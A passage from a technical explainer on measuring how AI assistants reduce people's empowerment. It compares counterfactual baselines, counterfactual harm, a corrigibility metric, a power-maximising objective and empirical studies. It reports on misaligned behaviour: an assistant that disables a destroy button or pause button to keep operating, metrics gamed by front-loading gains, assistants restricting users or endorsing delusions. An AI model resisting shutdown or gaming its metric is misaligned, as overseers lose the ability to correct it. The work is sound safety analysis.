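An assistant that leaves the door locked therefore shows a loss of 1.42 bits relative to the random assistant and no loss relative to an idle one. If the chance is 1% instead of 10%, the loss relative to the random assistant falls to about 0.25 bits.

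A random reference policy can also hide harm. Suppose an assistant that locks and unlocks doors at random would leave the resident with 2 bits of empowerment on average. An assistant that permanently bars four of her eight rooms also leaves her with 2 bits, so measured against the random policy it causes no loss.

The reference also changes with the list of actions, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so. If one in ten of its actions freezes her for three steps, she is frozen about 27% of the time ($1 - 0.9^3$), which lowers the standard for the trained assistant. The bottom row of the table may therefore use a worse reference than the rows above it, so the fall from 31% to 27% can't show that the power to freeze people made the assistant safer.

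By definition, the bystander's empowerment depends on what the trained assistant will do next. But the published procedure for estimating empowerment replaces the assistant's trained behaviour with random moves during the three steps over which it measures her influence. An assistant that would step into her path whenever she moved gets the same score as one that happens to be standing nearby. The results thus reflect the situations that trained assistants create more than what they would do in them.

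### Early gains and later losses

When gains can cancel losses over a run, discounting favours assistants that increase empowerment early and reduce it later. Yang and colleagues trained their assistants on runs of 50 steps with a discount of 0.99. Suppose the resident has eight places to go throughout a run with the reference assistant, but with the trained assistant she has 16 for the first 22 steps and four for the remaining 28.

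She is up 1 bit at each of the early steps, for a total of about 19.84 discounted bits. She is then down 1 bit for longer, but those steps total only 19.66. $D_B$ is slightly negative, so the assistant counts as having empowered her, although she has only half her rooms for most of the run, including at the end. If the assistant imposed the same restriction first and the extra places came later, $D_B$ would be clearly positive. Because the total stops at step 50, getting her rooms back after that would not change $D_B$.

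### Two ways of helping chess students

Researchers can use a real reference policy instead of a hypothetical one by giving two groups of people different assistants and comparing the results. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani did this with 216 chess-club members, who trained at home for 12 weeks. According to the project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, both versions of the training software alerted students to positions that had an optimal move, without revealing it, and gave feedback afterwards. One version also had a button that revealed the best move on demand.

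Students without a button for requesting AI help improved their play by 64%, and students with one improved by 30%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Students with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, so part of the gap may come from less practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained weeks after the training ended.

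Random assignment makes this good evidence that the button held students back *relative to the same software without it*. By that standard, students with the on-demand version lost more than half of the possible improvement. Both groups improved on average, so a starting-state baseline shows no loss, and the result doesn't imply that the software made anyone a weaker player. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that students in either group learned more than students who had no access to the platform. But the students without access weren't part of the experiment, and people who sign up for 12 weeks of chess training may differ from those who don't.

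Other experiments did randomly assign some people to have no AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three of them, with 1,222 participants in total, on fractions and reading comprehension. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without a chatbot (Live Science, *10 minutes is all it takes*, 2026). The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning for three more problems. The people who had used it skipped or failed more of these than the people who never had it.

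This is a loss relative to a no-AI baseline, but only over about 15 minutes. Glessmer doubts that it would last. Participants earned the same however long they took, so someone who had just lost a convenient tool had little reason to keep trying without it.

Both studies measured how well people do alone at chess or fractions, which isn't the same as measuring empowerment in bits. During the training games, the chess students with the button at first played better than the others, so whether the button reduced what they could achieve depends on whether they will have it when they play. The on-demand version may be no loss for a club player who always practises against the software, but for one who enters a tournament, where no such button exists, it is a loss compared with the version that only gave alerts.

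## How the person's own choices enter the comparison

Nobody watching the house can tell case 3, where the resident closes four rooms of her own accord, from case 4, where she closes them because of the assistant's advice. A designer who compares her situation with a hypothetical one therefore needs a model of the resident as well as a model of the house. There are three ways to supply it:

- *Replay her actions.* The designer records what she did and has the simulated resident do the same things at the same steps.
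- *Hold her policy fixed.* The designer keeps the rule by which she chooses, and lets it respond to whatever happens in the simulated house.
- *Let her policy adapt.* The rule itself may change, because somebody who has lived with an idle assistant for a year may have different habits from somebody who has lived with a busy one.

With the initial inaction baseline, replaying her actions gives the wrong answer in case 4:

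| Model of the resident | Case 3: baseline rooms at step 2 | Case 3: loss | Case 4: baseline rooms at step 2 | Case 4: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed actions | 4 | 0 bits | 4 | 0 bits |
| Policy that responds | 4 | 0 bits | 8 | 1 bit |

The replayed resident closes the rooms in case 4 even though nobody advised her to, so the assistant's advice appears to make no difference. Replayed actions may also make no sense in a different situation. If the real resident turns left to get around fallen boxes, the replayed resident also turns left, but into a wall.

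Replay works over a single step because the resident and the assistant choose their actions at the same moment, so hers can't be a response to its latest one. A stepwise baseline without rollouts can therefore reuse her actual action and needs no model of her. But for the same reason, it can't detect the effect of advice. Replay also doesn't help with enforcing a limit on the loss, which requires forecasting the loss before she acts.

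Whether the resident's policy can adapt matters when the assistant has changed her habits. Suppose she used to clear the corridor every evening, but the assistant took over the job and after some months she stopped thinking of it. Then the assistant stops, and clutter blocks four rooms. If the designer learns her policy from recent months and holds it fixed, the simulated resident ignores the clutter too, so the baseline is 2 bits and the loss is 0. If her policy can adapt, the simulated resident still clears the corridor because she never had help, so the baseline is 3 bits and the loss is 1 bit.

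### What current work assumes

Yang and colleagues use the same fixed policies for the user and the bystander with both the trained assistant and the reference assistant. The simulated people respond to the current state, so a bystander who plans her route can walk around a box, but she doesn't learn from repeated encounters with the assistant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may adapt to repeated disempowerment and leave this to future work. A real bystander might find another route, which would make her loss smaller than measured, or she might give up going out, which would make it larger.

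In Heitzig and Potham's model, people can respond to what an AI system has done, but not to its policy. A person's action depends on her goal and on the state of the world, which the system's past actions have helped to shape. Heitzig and Potham don't assume that people choose the best response to the system's policy, because people can't observe it. For example, a resident who has twice received bad advice may ignore the next piece of advice, but she can't react to a plan to lock the cellar tomorrow unless something has revealed the plan.

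This also means that the difference between a fixed and an adapting policy depends partly on what the state is defined to include. If the state includes the resident's memories and habits, a single fixed rule can describe how she learns. In the corridor example, the rule would be "clear the corridor if you are used to doing it", and the two houses would differ in whether she is used to it.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses an earlier model of the person's choices. With some probability she acts out of habit, and otherwise she tends to choose better actions without always choosing the best. She has fixed beliefs about how other people behave. When she weighs her options, she assumes that the AI system will take the worst action for her goal that it hasn't committed to avoiding. Heitzig and Potham say they make this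 last assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments, not for realism.

However, the baseline needs to reflect realistically what the person would choose. If the assistant has never promised to leave the door to the stairs unlocked, the model assumes the resident sees no point in going upstairs, though the real resident may sleep there every night. A baseline built on this model could treat the upstairs rooms as places she would rarely have reached anyway, and so measure little loss when the assistant blocks access to them.

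### Comparing averages and comparing individuals

Even a good model of the resident usually gives probabilities, because nobody can say for certain what she would have done. The designer can then compare two averages, or compare the same person under the same chance events and average afterwards. With $u$ standing for all the chance events, the two losses are

$$\text{loss}_{\text{avg}} = \max\big(\mathbb{E}_u[E(s'(u))] - \mathbb{E}_u[E(s(u))],\, 0\big)$$

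$$\text{loss}_{\text{ind}} = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\max\big(E(s'(u)) - E(s(u)),\, 0\big)\big]$$

Suppose 100 people have 3 bits of empowerment each, which means each has eight places to go. An assistant gives 50 of them 16 places and reduces the other 50 to four. The average is still 3 bits, so the first formula gives a loss of 0. But half of the people have lost 1 bit and half have gained 1 bit, so the second formula gives a loss of 0.5 bits.

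*Counterfactual harm* defines harm in the second way, with utility in place of bits and a default action as the baseline. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Assuming that treatment 2 is as likely to kill patients who would have survived as those who would have died, the results are:

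| | Recover | Die but would have lived untreated | Recover but would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |

Both treatments raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points. The paper proves that, in general, the difference in average utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximises average utility is therefore willing to add any amount of harm in exchange for an equal amount of benefit. To fix this, the paper proposes subtracting the harm again, multiplied by a weight, which would make an agent prefer treatment 1.

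Comparing individuals also reveals a loss that the averages hide. Suppose the resident would have closed four rooms with 10% probability, and the assistant always prevents this but bars four rooms itself with the same probability. Under shared chance events, there is a $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ probability that she would have kept all her rooms and the assistant barred four, so the loss is 0.09 bits.

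An assistant that looks only at outcomes may also interfere with a person's decisions. In another example from the paper, Alice invests \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain \$10, or cancel the investment and return the \$80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20, so a loss of \$100 becomes a loss of \$2,000. One that penalises variance never chooses the certain \$10, and if the penalty is large enough it cancels the investment, because it counts ordinary market risk as something it caused. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return.

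The paper then proves that any objective based only on actions and outcomes can fail in this way. Under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the objective's top-ranked action more harmful than an available alternative that is at least as good for the person on average. The theorem doesn't establish how often such changes occur in practice.

### What data can't settle

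Individuals are hard to compare because nobody observes the same person both with and without the assistant. Suppose that without an assistant, half of a town's residents would have eight rooms and the other half four, and that the assistant swaps the two groups' numbers. Half of the residents then lose 1 bit each, but a randomised trial would find the same mix of eights and fours with and without it, as if the assistant had no effect on anyone. The chess trial likewise shows that students with the on-demand button improved less on average, but not which of them would have done better without it.

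Calculating the individual loss therefore requires a causal model of how each outcome depends on actions and chance events. The designer uses what happened to infer what the chance events probably were, replaces the assistant's action with the baseline action, and recalculates the outcome with those events unchanged.

The resident's moods are among the chance events. Suppose she closes four rooms with 10% probability if left alone and 50% if the assistant advises it, and that she has just followed the advice. The chance that the advice made the difference, known as the *probability of necessity*, depends on an assumption that these percentages don't settle:

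| How her two possible reactions are related | Chance that she would have closed them anyway | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever she would close them unprompted, she would also close them if advised | 20% | 0.8 bits |
| The two reactions are independent | 10% | 0.9 bits |
| Whenever she would close them unprompted, she would refuse if advised | 0% | 1 bit |

If the designer doesn't know which assumption is right, *Counterfactual harm* suggests using an upper bound. When outcomes are either good or bad, the probability of harm can't exceed either the probability of the good outcome under the default or the probability of the bad outcome under the action. In the town, this gives a loss of at most 0.5 bits. The bound is cautious, but it assigns the same loss to a harmless assistant as to one that swaps the two groups. It also gives 20% for both medical treatments, so it no longer distinguishes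 the treatment that kills people from the one that doesn't.

### When somebody else would have caused the loss

Suppose a second machine would have barred the same four rooms a step later. Beckers and colleagues could still blame the first machine by holding fixed the fact that the second barred nothing. *Counterfactual harm* uses a similar method. In its example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. If we remove Alice's theft but hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing, Bob still has his clubs, so Alice harmed him. The paper calls this *path-specific* harm because it leaves out any effect the action has through someone else's response.

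Whether the resident lost anything can depend on whether we measure the path-specific loss or the total effect. Suppose her landlord was going to bar six rooms, but would bar none if he found any already barred. The assistant bars four, which leaves her with 2 bits. If the landlord can respond in the baseline, he bars six rooms there and leaves her two, or 1 bit, so the assistant has helped her by 1 bit. If we hold his actual behaviour fixed, he bars none in the baseline and she has 3 bits, so she has lost 1 bit because of the assistant.

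Most people would want to know why the assistant barred the rooms. The first answer seems fair if it was trying to forestall the landlord, and the second if it wanted somewhere to put boxes. But the rooms and the causal links are the same in both stories. *Counterfactual harm* makes this point by comparing two cases. In one, a thief takes a dollar before a better thief can take two. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The paper concludes that there is no single correct answer until one specifies which effects count. A rule for an assistant has to specify them in advance.

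Beckers and colleagues criticise comparisons that recognise only *but-for* causes, meaning those without which the outcome would not have happened. *Counterfactual harm* replies that their method, which allows any fact to be held at its actual value, can blame the wrong person. In one example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to save him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The method therefore counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, even though the first sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to save him.

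Searching through all the facts one might hold fixed also takes time. Twenty yes-or-no facts have over a million combinations. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to have too few variables for this to matter. That may be true of a courtroom argument, but it is less likely for an assistant that checks every action.

### When the person and the assistant both caused the loss

In case 4, both the assistant's advice and the resident's decision are but-for causes. If either had been missing, she would still have eight rooms. Each therefore accounts for the full 1 bit, so adding their shares gives 2 bits, although she lost only 1.

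A designer could instead measure only what the assistant took away directly, leaving out any loss it caused by influencing her decision. Replaying her actions does this correctly because it holds her decision fixed, but replay is a mistake if the question is whether the assistant caused the loss by any route. A designer might prefer the narrower measure because it doesn't penalise honest advice. But the assistant could then persuade her to close every room but one without any measured loss.

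A responsive model has the opposite weakness, because it gives the same 1-bit loss whether the assistant truthfully explained her heating bill or lied to her about damp. Telling these two cases apart requires an account of which influences on a person are acceptable.

### Changes in what the person wants

In 2024 Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to write such an account into a formal measure of corrigibility. His version of empowerment measures how strongly a person's values affect the world through her actions. By itself, it would let an assistant reshape her values if that increased her power. Harms therefore multiplied the assistant's effect on her power by a term that compares her values with what they would have been under a *null policy*, in which the assistant does nothing:

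$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)$$

Here $V$ stands for her values, $\pi$ is the assistant's policy and $\pi_0$ is the null policy. The function $\text{sim}$ is 1 if the two probability distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Harms suggests $e^{-D}$ as one option, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

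Suppose that with an idle assistant, there is a 90% chance that the resident wants to keep all eight rooms and a 10% chance that she would rather have a smaller home. After a long conversation with the assistant, the chances are 50% each. Then

$$D = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

and the similarity is 0.6. The assistant loses 40% of its score whether it manipulated her or helped her to think.

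Harms himself objected that the measure discourages help that people would endorse on reflection, even something as harmless as discussing the history of philosophy. A reader added that it stops the assistant from protecting a person against manipulation by others. If an advertiser would have changed the person's values had the assistant done nothing, preserving those values counts as a deviation from the baseline. Harms agreed, and noted that in the extreme case the assistant might manipulate the person on the advertiser's behalf.

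He suggested comparing her values with what they would be if the assistant froze for a moment. An assistant could then build her a refuge from advertisers, because a brief pause in the work would hardly affect what she wants. But the comparison is stepwise, so many small changes could still add up, and it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad within a step. Another reader proposed allowing as much influence as is ordinary for the task, so that a request to teach philosophy would permit some change of mind. Harms thought this was promising but worried that the assistant might use the allowance for somebody else's propaganda.

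Harms has since warned that his formalism is critically flawed. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) still lists designing a formal metric of corrigibility as future work.

### What a wrong model does to each baseline

Suppose a model gives a probability $q$ that the resident would have closed the four rooms by herself. The initial inaction baseline then averages $3 - q$ bits at step 2, and since she actually has 2 bits, the measured loss is $1 - q$ bits. The correct loss is 0 in case 3 and 1 bit in case 4. If the model doesn't distinguish the cases and gives $q = 0.5$ for both, the measure attributes a loss of half a bit to the assistant in each.

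Stepwise rollouts are less sensitive to prediction errors because they compare two predictions, and errors common to both cancel. If the model wrongly predicts that she will keep all eight rooms in case 3, the error appears in both rollouts and the loss is still 0. With the initial inaction baseline, the same error produces a loss of 1 bit. But errors about how she responds to the assistant don't cancel. If the model predicts that she will ignore the advice in case 4, the measured loss is 0 instead of 0.9 bits.

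| Baseline | What the designer has to predict about her | Effect of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing, if scoring after the event | None, but her own decisions count against the assistant |
| Initial inaction | Everything she would have done since the start | False losses or missed ones, which can persist and grow |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | At most one action, which the designer can replay | Little, but the comparison misses delayed responses |
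| Stepwise, with rollouts | What she will do after the action and after a no-op | Shared errors often cancel, while errors about her response to the assistant remain |
| No AI | Her habits and purchases in a life without the assistant | Dependence disappears, or the model invents it |
| Another assistant | How she would respond to that assistant | The assistant gets blame or credit for a difference that isn't there |

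The hardest behaviour to predict is often behaviour the designer has been unable to observe. If the assistant gives advice all day, the designer has no record of how the resident decides without it. The designer could keep the assistant silent on randomly chosen days and see how often the resident closes rooms. That would show how she behaves on a day without advice, but not how she would live if she had never come to expect it.

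## Measures that use no counterfactual

A designer who can't reliably predict how the resident would have lived with an idle assistant, or with none, may look for a measure that doesn't depend on that prediction. The designer could set a fixed minimum for the resident's empowerment, have the assistant maximize it, or study records of what happens when people use assistants.

### A fixed minimum

A floor replaces the baseline's empowerment with a constant $F$:

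$$\text{shortfall}_t = \max\big(F - E(s_t),\, 0\big)$$

Computing the shortfall takes a single count of rooms. But with a floor of 2 bits, the assistant may take away four of a resident's eight rooms, because the remaining four give exactly 2 bits. There is no shortfall in any of the four cases in the house, including the one with the falling boxes.

A neighbour who could reach only two rooms before her assistant arrived has 1 bit of empowerment, so the shortfall is 1 bit on the first day. The assistant incurs a penalty of $\beta$ at every step until she can reach two more rooms. If the floor is a hard limit, it forbids even doing nothing. She may well deserve the help, but a rule against reducing her empowerment was not meant to require it.

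Raising the floor to 3 bits counts the falling boxes as a violation, but it also counts the resident's own decision to close four rooms. For her, the floor now equals the starting-state baseline and brings the same duty to prevent every loss. Somebody with 64 options can still lose 56 of them without falling below the floor.

A floor can prevent losses of empowerment that some baselines allow. A tolerance of 0.1 bits per step eventually lets a person's empowerment fall to zero, but a floor stops the decline at $F$. Under the no-AI baseline, an assistant that has put out a fire may then lock seven of the resident's rooms, which a floor of 2 bits would prevent. A floor therefore works better as an added limit alongside a baseline than as a replacement for one.

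Setting a minimum for empowerment in bits doesn't ensure that the remaining options are useful. Suppose the assistant swaps the locks so that every key opens a different door from the one on its label. The resident can still end up in any of eight rooms, so her empowerment is still 3 bits, but if she trusts the labels she never reaches the room she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for what they call *goal revelation*, the information that an observer gets about a person's goal by watching what happens. Changing which goal leads to which outcome can leave this information the same while reducing the person's chance of attaining any goal to zero.

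They also derive a lower bound on revelation that a company could estimate from the logs of a deployed system. The bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rate at which people attain the goal they pursue and the rate at which chance would satisfy it. If the resident always reaches the room she wants, and chance would put her there one time in eight, the bound is 3 bits. If she succeeds nine times in ten, it is 2.25 bits, and if she does no better than chance, it is 0. A designer could set a minimum for the bound without simulating an idle assistant. Somebody would still have to know what she was trying to do, and a fall in the bound wouldn't show who caused it.

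### Maximising human power

An assistant could choose whatever leaves people with the most power, instead of keeping their power above a certain level. Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective of this kind in 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The formulas below come from the revised version.

They begin with one person $h$ and one goal $g$ that she might have, such as being in the kitchen. Her capability $C_h^g(s)$ is the discounted probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it. It is 1 if state $s$ already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is

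$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount for delay. If the world reaches a final state without satisfying the goal, the capability is 0. Her individual power combines her capabilities for all possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$. Ignoring delay, eight reliable rooms still give the resident 3 bits. If four of the doors stick half the time, the sum is $4 + 4 \times 0.5^2 = 5$, which gives her about 2.32 bits.

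Two more formulas combine people and then moments in time:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

$P$ measures everybody's power at one moment, and a larger $\xi$ gives more weight to the people with the least power. $L$ covers the whole future. The assistant's discount is $\gamma_r$, $\eta$ sets its aversion to unequal power over time, and $\rho$ sets its aversion to uncertainty. The assistant favours actions with a high expected $L$ but doesn't always choose the one with the highest, because the metric may omit aspects of power that matter.

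These formulas have no baseline. The assistant compares its possible actions with one another, and it carries the boxes to the cellar because stacking them in the corridor would leave the resident with fewer rooms. Without a baseline, the objective doesn't distinguish between taking rooms away and failing to provide them. An assistant that leaves the resident with eight rooms when it could have given her 16 scores the same as one that blocks eight of her 16, if she ends up with the same eight rooms for the same length of time.

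### What the parameters decide

Choosing the parameters settles the questions that a baseline would have answered, such as how much a later loss counts. For a single resident, with $\zeta = 2$, eight reliable rooms and $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$, each step adds $1/k$ to the sum in $L$, where $k$ is the number of rooms. The assistant tries to keep this sum small.

Suppose the assistant can either leave her with eight rooms throughout, or give her 16 for a while and four ever after. The second plan lowers the penalty by $1/16$ at each early step and raises it by $1/8$ at each later one, so it wins if the early steps carry more than two thirds of the discounted weight. At $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the good period has to last only 11 steps, and at 0.99 it has to last 110. Aversion to inequality over time doesn't rule this trade out, but it raises the threshold to two thirds from the one half that would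 apply if the assistant simply added up bits.

Another choice is whose loss the assistant may trade for whose gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to $k$ others who have 1 bit each can justify taking one person's last bit, as long as $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. At $\xi = 1$, this protects the person against one beneficiary but not against two. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, and the assistant can take one person's bit to raise the other two to 3 bits each. The sum in $P$ falls from $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ to $1 + 2 \times 0.125 = 1.25$, so $P$ rises from about −0.58 to −0.32 and the assistant prefers the trade.

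Larger values of $\xi$ raise the number of beneficiaries needed to outweigh one person's loss, but at any finite value, enough beneficiaries can still outweigh it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that even this degree of inequality aversion might seem extreme. Yet a baseline applied to each person separately would record that person's loss of 1 bit whatever the others gained.

People with more than one bit have less protection. In the 2025 version, which uses $\xi = 1$, Heitzig and Potham calculate that, when people have many options, taking one option from somebody who has $k$ can be offset by giving two to another person who has $k$, or five to somebody who has $2k$.

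The assumed behaviour of people also affects what counts as a loss. Heitzig and Potham let people make mistakes, and their model makes mistakes more likely when there are more options to choose from. If each option satisfies a different goal, the best number to offer is roughly

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person chooses what she wants. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\beta_h = 2$, this gives about six options. An assistant with that estimate would raise the resident's measured power by closing two of her eight rooms. With $\beta_h = 3$, the best number is about 19, and closing the same two rooms is a loss. The effect is useful when it prevents an assistant from burying somebody in menus, but it also means that an assistant that underestimates a person has a reason to restrict her.

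The list of possible goals raises the same problem as weighting rooms against sheds. Heitzig and Potham point out that a goal listed in many slightly different versions gets more weight than one listed once.

### Irreversible changes

Suppose the resident asks the assistant to brick up four rooms. Once it does, she can't change her mind, so waiting leaves her the choice for longer. But if it never obeyed, she couldn't attain the goal of having the rooms closed. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will ask for confirmation and eventually comply.

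They illustrate this with a person who wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ each time. The assistant acts only after $k$ matching answers, and starts again if they differ. It chooses $k$ to maximise her discounted probability of getting what she wants:

$$\frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\big(1 - (1-\epsilon)^k - \epsilon^k\big)}$$

With $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and an error rate of 10%, the assistant asks for one confirmation, because her capability for each goal is then 0.964, compared with 0.891 if it obeys at once and 0.958 if it asks for two.

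The calculation assumes an assistant that cares only about her current power ($\gamma_r = 0$). According to the 2025 paper, a more patient assistant asks more often. That is reassuring if she gave the order by mistake. But if she thought it through, the assistant is delaying her decision because it values her ability to make it, and the designer's choice of $\gamma_r$ affects how long she waits.

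Switching the assistant off can also be irreversible. In another stylized situation, the assistant can disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good, and leaves the pause button working. It may disable the pause button too if people depend heavily on the assistant. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without. A working pause button adds 1 bit, and a pause takes away 10. The assistant leaves the button working only if it expects her to press it in fewer than about one in 11 steps.

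To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant plan as if there were a small chance at each step that it will stop working permanently. With a 2% chance per step and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, about two thirds of the discounted weight falls on the time after the failure. An assistant that opens every door for a resident without keys would then have a strong reason to leave her a set. But to work this out, it has to predict how she would live with an inert assistant, which is the prediction an inaction rollout requires.

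### Using power as a limit

Heitzig and Potham also consider using their metric to limit an assistant that serves a particular user. An action is permissible if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big] \le \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1 - \gamma_r}$$

The right-hand side represents a future in which everybody's combined power stays at today's level forever, so the rule uses the current state as its baseline. It therefore forbids even doing nothing if the resident is about to close four rooms herself. Heitzig and Potham warn that limits of this general kind may be impossible to satisfy.

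### How far the objective has been tested

The 2025 paper reports one small experiment. A simulated human stands behind a locked door in a gridworld, and a robot that doesn't know her goal learns to increase her power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This supports the claim that an assistant can learn to help without guessing a person's goal. The experiment included only one human, so it couldn't test trade-offs between people.

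Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and empirical validation to a companion paper, which doesn't appear to be out yet. Later work by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, with Heitzig as a co-author, consists of theorems and simulations in randomly generated one-step environments. Individual power, goal revelation and empowerment were correlated in these simulations, but any two of them ranked the same state best only about half the time. An assistant may therefore behave quite differently depending on which measure it is told to maximise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself.

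### Judging records of real use

A researcher can also skip the simulation and read what people and assistants wrote to each other. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

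- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- her value judgments are not authentically her own, or
- her actions don't fit her values.

This standard uses truth and the person's own values instead of a counterfactual. The resident who closes four rooms on the assistant's advice is disempowered if it lied to her about damp, but not if it told her the truth about her heating bill and a smaller home suits her. A prediction of her behaviour can't distinguish these two cases.

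But the definition doesn't count lost options. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation, if she understands it and acts on her own values. When the boxes fall and block four rooms, a resident loses 1 bit, but by this definition she is no less empowered if she knows what happened and responds as she sees fit.

The definition also does not count the loss of a skill in itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss counts only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. The resident who has forgotten where her keys are would probably not count as disempowered while the assistant opens every door. The study records reliance on the assistant, but as an *amplifying factor* that may make disempowerment more likely.

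#### What the conversations contained

A transcript rarely shows what somebody's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A language model rated this potential from none to severe in each conversation that passed an initial filter. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations. One example is an assistant confirming a delusion. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was less common, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations.

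The researchers also looked for signs that the potential for disempowerment had been realized. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because users who regret a message may not return to the same conversation to say so, and users who still believe something false have no reason to complain.

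Asking users whether they liked the conversation wouldn't solve this. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, approval was above average when the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe, and when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average only when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, and those signs often included regret.

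#### The limits of a single transcript

Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't see whether a single request for advice was the start of a habit. Their ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level can separate moderate from severe. The results may not carry over to other assistants, which have different users and behave differently.

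A more basic difficulty is that the definition of disempowerment itself depends on a counterfactual. A conversation counts as disempowering to the extent that it moves a person towards false beliefs, judgments that aren't her own or actions that don't fit her values, compared with where she would otherwise have been. In the study, belief distortion arose mostly when the assistant agreed with what users already thought, and seldom when it invented something. A user who arrives convinced that her neighbours are spying on her, for example, leaves with the same belief. The transcript shows that the assistant encouraged her, but not whether she would have kept the belief anyway or whether a friend would have talked her out of it.

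The same gap makes trends hard to explain. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The assistant may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, and recommend interviews, studies over several sessions and randomised trials.

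### Counting how much people use AI

Adoption figures are easier to collect than ratings of transcripts, but they can't distinguish use that empowers people from use that disempowers them. Suppose AI writes 100% of the code at two firms, so their adoption figures are the same. The programmers at one firm use it to build things they couldn't have built by themselves, while those at the other approve changes they don't understand because nobody has time to check them.

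The transcript study shows how misleading it could be to treat heavy use as a sign of disempowerment. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, but fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which were a much smaller share of the total. To tell the two firms apart, someone would have to find out whether the programmers ever reject a change and what happens when they do.
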